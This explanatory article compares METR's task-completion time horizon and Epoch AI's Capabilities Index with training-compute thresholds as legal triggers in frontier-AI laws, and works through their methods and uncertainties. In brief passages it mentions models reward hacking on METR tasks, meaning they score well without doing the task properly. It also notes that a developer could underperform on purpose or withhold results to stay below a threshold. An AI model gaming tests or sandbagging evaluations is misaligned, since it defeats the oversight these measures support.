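# General AI capability scores as legal thresholds: task time horizons and composite indices

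## Why would a law use a general capability score instead of training compute?

General capability scores are numbers that summarize how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs across a wide range of tasks. Research organizations publish them mainly to track progress, whereas legislators writing a law on the most advanced AI models need a way to identify those models. Most such laws now use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*), so a training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year.

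Two published scores could replace or supplement that count. The task-completion time horizon, from the evaluation organization METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, is a composite index, a single number calculated from a model's results on many tests. Both scores describe what a model can do rather than how much computation was used to train it.

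### What a legal trigger does

A legal trigger is the condition in a law that, once met, places a duty on a model or its developer. It has to be fairly precise because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, people can't comply with or enforce a rule about a category of product unless they can tell which products it covers. If the line is vague, some companies take on duties they do not have, others break the law by accident, and the courts have to settle the scope. Any line will also be a little arbitrary. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that group's work, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) compare the problem to setting a speed limit, which governments do even though there is no deep reason to choose 65 miles per hour over 66.

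A law can use a metric in several ways. The simplest is to decide who is covered. A metric can also determine which covered developers have additional duties, as annual revenue does in three American states. Or it can create a presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless someone disproves it. The European Union uses compute in this way. Heim and Koessler explain that a developer whose model passes the threshold may still demonstrate that the model does not pose systemic risk. The use with the least legal effect is to trigger a regulator's review of a threshold. California and New York schedule their reviews by the calendar, but a jump in a published score could trigger them instead.

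Training compute is a proxy for the risk legislators care about. Heim and Koessler argue that crude proxies should trigger only light and reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator. A burdensome or irreversible duty needs a measure closer to the risk itself.

### The compute thresholds in current law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it when he took office, but the idea had already spread.

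The European threshold is ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as consolidated on July 27, 2026 and published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Compute is only one of the criteria for doing so, and the annex reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists the number of parameters and the quality of the training data.

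The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, uses training compute alone to decide which foundation models count as frontier models. The threshold is "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The act defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

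The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word and uses the same revenue tier. The governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also uses 10^26 operations. It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts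 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

Article 51, SB 53 and the RAISE Act's definitions do not mention the time horizon or the ECI, and the Illinois definition also uses compute, according to the law firms. No pending bill is known to name either measure. This finding is tentative because bills are numerous and their texts change quickly, and federal proposals from the autumn of 2026 in particular could overturn it.

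### The case for counting compute

SB 53 briefly describes what a threshold should be like. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell that it will be covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Compute does well on all three. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan it carefully and know the approximate total before they start. SB 53 can therefore cover a developer that has only "initiated the training" of a large enough model. This matters for any duty that applies during training, such as Heim and Koessler's example of protecting a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) from theft. Compute is also simple to calculate from the model's design and the amount of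 training data, or from records of hardware use. And a company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same, so the law still serves its purpose. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a score on a specific benchmark, which a developer might be able to change without changing the model much. Compute also tracks cost. By their 2024 estimate, the computation for a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a special exemption.

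When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute. They would count only pretraining, the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. California and New York count the later stages too. A model close to a threshold could therefore fall above or below it depending on the method. Heim and Koessler were not very worried about such details, since the compute in large pretraining runs was growing about fourfold a year and most models would not be near any threshold for long.

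### Where compute falls short

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model every year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace holds, a level of performance that once required 10^26 operations requires only about 10^25 two and a half years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones California's legislators had in mind while staying far below the state's threshold.

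What developers do after pretraining further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while using little computation themselves. Arnold and Bernardo add distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and inference scaling, in which a model uses more computation on each answer. The state definitions count only training, so they miss the computation used in inference scaling. Arnold and Bernardo still defend compute because, for any fixed amount of inference computation, the model with more training compute tends to do better. That supports using training compute to rank models of the same generation, but it is a weaker argument for a fixed threshold that may stay in a statute for a decade.

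Compute thresholds can also cover too many models as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the doubling time for computation per dollar at 2.1 years for the processors used in machine learning. They wrote that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. By 2026 a handful of models had passed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which also cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will presumably be ordinary models by the standards of 2030. Lowering the threshold to cover the efficient models would also cover more of the ordinary ones, so changing the number cannot fix both errors at once.

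Compute is also only indirectly related to harm. SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Heim and Koessler explain how compute relates to such events. More compute is correlated with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier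 Model”* calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxy are prone to stop matching their purpose.

### What a capability score changes

A capability score removes one of those layers. If a small, efficient model can do what a giant one did three years earlier, the two should get similar scores, and a threshold on the score would cover both without an amendment to the law. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, sought this benefit by adding a performance comparison to its compute threshold. Lawmakers would still have to infer risk from capability, and a very capable model may be harmless in the hands of the people who use it.

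Capability is much harder to measure than compute. Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-bench comprises 204 varied tasks. Benchmarks become saturated over time, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Suppose a statute covered every model that scored above 90% on some exam. A few years later the leading model might score 98% and a dozen cheap ones 96%, and legislators could not raise the threshold by much because the scale stops at 100. Heim and Koessler call compute durable and say that capability benchmarks may quickly become outdated. The time horizon and the ECI are both attempts to solve this problem. The time horizon uses tasks of very different lengths, and the ECI combines many benchmarks on one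 scale.

Timing is the harder problem, because a model can't be tested before it exists and a score usually arrives only after training. A law based on scores can still regulate release, but it can't easily impose duties on the training run, and a developer may already be using the model internally before anyone has tested it. SB 53 treats such internal use as a source of catastrophic risk. For this reason, Heim and Koessler concluded in 2024 that capability evaluations could not yet serve as the first filter and should come after a compute threshold, to determine which safeguards a model needs. Arnold and Bernardo also recommend combining compute thresholds with capability evaluations. But if only models above the compute threshold are tested, efficient models below it will go untested, even though a capability score was meant to catch them.

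### Six tests for a legal metric

The California working group's draft listed three considerations for a threshold: how early one can determine the result, how measurable it is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo proposed adding how closely it is linked to risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is to the regulated party, and how flexible it is. These lists suit a quantity like compute, which nobody has to invent, but they become six tests when applied to a score that some organization must design, run and periodically revise.

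- Scores must be comparable over time. A threshold written in one year has to mean the same thing when a regulator applies it to a model several years later. Compute passes in the narrow sense that an operation remains an operation, though the capability behind it changes.
- There must be room at the top, so that the measure still separates models much stronger than today's. Compute has no ceiling.
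- Different testers should get about the same result for the same model. Repeatability includes resistance to gaming, since a developer that can lower its score by making less effort on the test can choose whether the law applies to it.
- The score needs a link to the hazards that the law addresses, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This is where compute is weakest.
- The result has to come in time for the duty it triggers. A score that arrives after release is useless for a duty that applies before it.
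- The measure should not depend on the choices of one body. No single organization owns the definition of an arithmetic operation. METR, by contrast, selects the tasks behind its time horizon, and Epoch AI selects the benchmarks behind the ECI, so a technical revision by either could bring a developer under a statute, or release it, without a vote by any legislature.

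## How is a task-completion time horizon measured?

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

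### Choosing tasks and timing people

Most of the original tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software problems. These 97 tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. Early models could do almost none of these tasks, so the researchers wrote 66 single-step tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds. One of these is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

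Software scores every attempt. Each task must be one coherent piece of work. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

The human baseline is the time skilled people need for a task. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average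 would. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

The researchers had no human times for 21 of the original tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves. Long tasks rely on estimates much more often. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them. A legal threshold of eight hours or more would therefore depend mainly on judgements of how long the tasks should take. Measuring more of them would be expensive, since each attempt takes a skilled professional at least a full working day and may well fail. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

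METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for them raises models' horizons by 28–47%. METR thinks a bias in the other direction probably makes its times too long, because the people it hires lack the background that someone doing the job every day would have.

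Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to resolve a small set of real issues in METR's code. A job that takes a contractor four hours would therefore take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, so METR's horizons are best read in contractor hours. A statute that referred only to "a skilled human" would leave unclear whether to use contractors' or maintainers' times.

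### Running the models

A model needs a harness to do these tasks, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR first adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model on a separate test set, up to a limit on time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The original study ran each model about eight times on each task, and METR now does six runs.

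Each run is then scored as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a continuous score, the researchers chose a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, and change the result where necessary.

The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is short enough for a legal duty that applies at release if the tester has access to the model beforehand. But a law could not simply wait for METR to publish a number, because METR does not promise to test every model. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

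### Fitting the curve

The results are a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR summarizes them by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each task length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
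- β is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

METR knows t and the outcome of each run, and fits h and β to them for each model. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8 on the same curve. METR gives less weight to tasks that are close variants of one another, so that a large family of them does not dominate the result.

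METR's method resembles item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty on one scale. In item response theory, a question's difficulty is normally estimated from test-takers' answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so its scores are in minutes and hours.

The curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a given model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose at close to the constant rate METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are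 tenfold increases. A legal threshold of 30 minutes would leave less room above a model with a 3-minute horizon than legislators might expect.

### A worked example

On the original tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve.

The calculation uses log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 80% the odds are 4 and the log-odds are about 1.386. With logarithms to base 2 for the task lengths, each unit is one doubling:

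- Distance between the two points: log2(289 / 27) ≈ 3.42 doublings
- Slope: β ≈ 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405 in log-odds per doubling

In other words, each time the task gets twice as long, the odds of success fall by about a third.

A one-hour task is log2(289 / 60) ≈ 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The log-odds of success are 0.405 × 2.27 ≈ 0.92, which gives a success rate of about 71%. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are about −0.30 and the success rate is about 43%. Making the task eight times as long therefore lowers the success rate by less than 30 percentage points. Because the slope is so shallow, a small error in measured success rates causes a large error in the estimated horizon.

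### How precise is the result?

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means resampling its own data. It draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, so some come up more than once and others not at all. METR then fits the curve again to each sample. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, and the 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons.

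For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or from under 2 hours to about 21. Version 1.1 changed the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to 170–729. METR still calls its intervals very wide. If a law set the threshold at four hours, both estimates would put the model above it, but both intervals would also include values well below it. (All of these figures predate a correction that METR made to its fitting in March 2026.)

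The bootstrap treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in them, the intervals widened by a modest 14%, but this accounts only for random error. If METR's baseliners were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

Much of the error is common to all models, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's score. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler reached the same conclusion after finding that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasters, but a fixed legal threshold depends on a particular model's horizon.

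### What the number does not mean

The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long a model can run by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, although it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes the score as the longest task a model can do before setting out the curve-fitting method. A law that copied this loose description would define a different quantity.

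At the 50% horizon, a model fails half of its attempts, so the horizon is also not the length of job one can trust it to do. The failures are spread unevenly across tasks. In the tracker's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only the horizon can't tell which group a new task belongs to.

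The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring and rarely involve other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. Almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields such as self-driving.

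OpenAI's data suggest that its agents did worse on real research than an older model did on benchmark tasks of similar length. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous year, implies success rates of 53–63% and 43–53% on METR tasks of the same lengths. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates, and its staff presumably choose which tasks to give to an agent.

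The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks an AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. His argument is a good reason not to read a four-hour horizon in a statute as four hours of a professional's job. It is a weaker objection to ranking models by their horizons, which requires only that models with higher scores also tend to do better at real work.

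### Why a law would have to choose between 50% and 80%

"A time horizon of four hours" is an incomplete legal standard unless it specifies a success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 meets it at a 50% success rate but falls far short at 80%. A regulator also cannot convert one figure into the other with a standard multiplier. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon is almost 11 times shorter.

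The choice also affects how models compare with one another. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post that reported METR's results, lists an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is therefore more than twice GPT-5's at 50% but only two minutes longer at 80%. The same calculation as before gives GPT-5 a steeper slope of about 0.565, and the implied success rates are as follows.

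| Task length in human time | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 17% |

The curves cross at about 21 minutes. If a law used a 90% success rate, GPT-5 would have the longer horizon, at about nine minutes to the other model's seven. A difference this small is well within the margin of error, but it shows that the choice of success rate can determine which of two models a law covers.

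Which rate is better depends partly on the harm the law is meant to prevent. A high success rate is relevant where a single failure could do serious harm, such as when a company lets a model operate equipment unattended. But someone attacking a computer network can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. The GPT-5 example shows that attempts aren't independent, since repetition doesn't help with a task the model always fails. Still, a model that succeeds only sometimes may be enough for an attacker, which favours the 50% figure or even a lower one.

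The 50% point is usually easier to locate than the 80% point because the model sometimes succeeds at both shorter and longer tasks. The 80% point depends more on the slope. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it also falls in the range where Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length, so a slightly different success rate could move it a long way.

For the strongest models, the 80% horizon may be more reliable than the 50% horizon. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks, and a model whose 50% horizon exceeds that limit could still have an 80% horizon within the range of tasks that people have timed.

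METR doesn't currently report a time horizon at a much higher success rate, such as 99%, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 that far gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly shows that a regulator can learn little from the curve about near-perfect reliability.

### The trend and the newest tasks

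Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. Version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the recent trend steeper.

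At these rates, a threshold that covers only the leading model when a legislature debates it could cover many ordinary models by the time the law takes effect. California, for example, reviews its definitions annually. Between reviews, the leading model's time horizon would grow about 3.6-fold at the long-run rate and about 17-fold at the rate since 2024.

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to its full title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which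 summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to researchers' daily work, but grading them takes expert judgement, and two graders may disagree about a borderline case. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

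## How is the Epoch Capabilities Index calculated?

Epoch AI collects models' scores on dozens of existing benchmarks and uses them to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Unlike the time horizon, the ECI doesn't use measurements of how long tasks take humans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but the index belongs to Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also published the code (linked from its *Overview*), so anyone with the same scores can repeat the calculation.

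### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose a regulator wants to compare Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, with GPT-5. In an older edition of Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult mathematics competition. Neither model has a score on the other's test, but some models have scores on both. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-4o mini scored 91% and 7%. The competition problems are evidently much harder, so GPT-5 is far ahead of Llama 2-70B.

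Item response theory, a technique from educational testing, makes this kind of inference for all the models and benchmarks at once. It works only if enough models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

performance = σ(α × [C − D])

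- C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.
- σ is the same logistic function as in METR's curve.

METR's formula has the same form, but uses the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task in place of D. Epoch AI has to estimate C, D and α together, so new scores for one model can slightly change the ECI of another model that nobody has retested.

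Standard item response theory uses a model's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues instead use its average score on the whole benchmark, because question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would give it about twice the weight, even though the questions and answers were the same.

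### What ten points change

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is:

- Capability minus difficulty: 150 − 145.4 = 4.6
- Multiplied by the slope: 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97
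- Expected score: σ(0.97) ≈ 72%

The same calculation at other levels gives the following scores, apart from small differences due to rounding.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 adds 20 percentage points to a model's expected score on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models near its difficulty well but saturates quickly. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so ARC-AGI would separate leading models well for about a year and WeirdML for about two and a half years. The index can stay useful longer than either because harder benchmarks can still separate models after easier ones saturate.

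The scale is linear in the sense that ten more points always add 10 × α to the log-odds of the expected score, whether the model starts at 100 or 140. Epoch AI says the two gains should, in theory, be equally impressive. This doesn't mean they have equal effects on the economy or public safety.

### Which benchmarks go in, and who runs them

The index now uses 41 benchmarks. The list in the 2025 paper includes common-sense questions (WinoGrande), operating a computer (OSWorld), working out where a photograph was taken (GeoBench), story writing and cybersecurity exercises (Cybench). Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks on that list itself:

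- FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics problems
- GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions
- MATH Level 5
- OTIS Mock AIME
- SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software.

The other scores come from benchmark creators, independent leaderboards and model developers. These testers don't all use the same harness. When Ho and colleagues had several results for a model under different test conditions, they used the highest.

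Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Its criteria don't include whether a benchmark measures dangerous capabilities. It also added older, easier benchmarks to place weaker models more precisely, and took many of those scores from developers' own reports. It leaves out leaderboards that rank models by Elo rating because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1. The index did not include METR's tasks at launch, although *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch discussion on LessWrong, says Epoch AI might add them. Keeping them out has some value for a legislature, which can then use each measure to check the other.

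Epoch AI accepts scores that developers report, but acknowledges that developers may publish only their best ones. It tries to reduce this bias by adding its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which are published however well the model does. This is a sensible precaution against exaggeration, but a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would have the opposite incentive, and could publish its worst results or none at all.

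### Estimating the scores and their uncertainty

Ho and colleagues used least squares, a standard way to find the single set of values that best fits the data. On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI announced a switch to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values instead. Epoch AI made the switch to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly, according to its *Our latest work*.

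The new method starts with almost no assumptions about how capable a model is or how hard a benchmark is. It then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in proportion to how plausible each set is given the observed scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The method does not use the model's release date, developer or training compute.

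Because every draw includes all the models, Epoch AI can count how often one model scores higher than another, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. A regulator could likewise count how often a model scores above a threshold. If it did so in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the estimated probability that the model qualified would be 90%.

The method also allows for noise, since a model rarely gets exactly the score that the formula predicts. The typical error on a benchmark is:

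standard deviation = 2s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level, which Epoch AI estimates from the data. If s is 0.10, a model's actual score will typically differ from its expected score by about 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, and by about 4 when it is 95%. Because each benchmark has its own noise level, one with erratic results has less influence on the index than a consistent one with the same slope.

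A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its normalized scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. Very high and very low scores provide little information about a model's ability, because a model that scores 99% could be slightly or vastly too strong for the test. If a model qualifies, the calculation uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

This rule could delay a legal determination, because a new model has no ECI until someone has tested it on four benchmarks of suitable difficulty. Fewer existing benchmarks will be suitable as models improve. In 2023, GPT-4's score of 92% on GSM8K would already have been too high for that benchmark to count towards the four.

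### Why only differences on the scale have meaning

Capability and difficulty affect the expected score only through the difference between them, so adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty wouldn't change any predictions. Neither would halving all the capabilities and difficulties and doubling every slope. Benchmark results therefore can't determine where the scale's zero is or how large one unit should be.

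Epoch AI settles both by convention, using two anchor models, whose scores it fixes by definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. If c is a model's capability on the original scale, the conversion is:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

One ECI point is thus a twentieth of the gap between these two models. In the older edition of the data, that gap corresponds to an increase from 7% to 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath. A score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C. The scale has no maximum. At launch, it also had no human baseline and no score that corresponded to human-level AI.

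Epoch AI applies the conversion to each draw separately, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two anchors therefore have no uncertainty intervals, even though Epoch AI's measurements of them are imperfect. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to the anchors, and so include the uncertainty about the anchors as well.

The effect grows with distance from the anchors. If the gap between the anchors were really 10% smaller than estimated, a model that seemed to be 20 points above GPT-5 would actually be 22 points above it, while a model that seemed to be one point above would hardly move. Scores that Epoch AI published from data of September 1, 2026 show this pattern, although they predate the Bayesian method. The 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (which scored 149.6), 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 (162.5) and almost 18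 points for LLaMA-7B (96). Some models also have wider intervals because they have fewer useful benchmark scores.

A threshold of 150 would therefore clearly mean "at least as capable as GPT-5" and would fall where the scale is most precise. A threshold of 170 would be harder to interpret and apply. The statute would also have to identify the index by its publisher and edition. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors, and Anthropic has an internal version whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organization.

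### How well one number predicts benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, to check how closely the formula reproduced the actual scores. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These are good results for a method that describes each model by a single number, but the researchers had fitted the formula to the same scores, and predicting the results of new tests would be harder.

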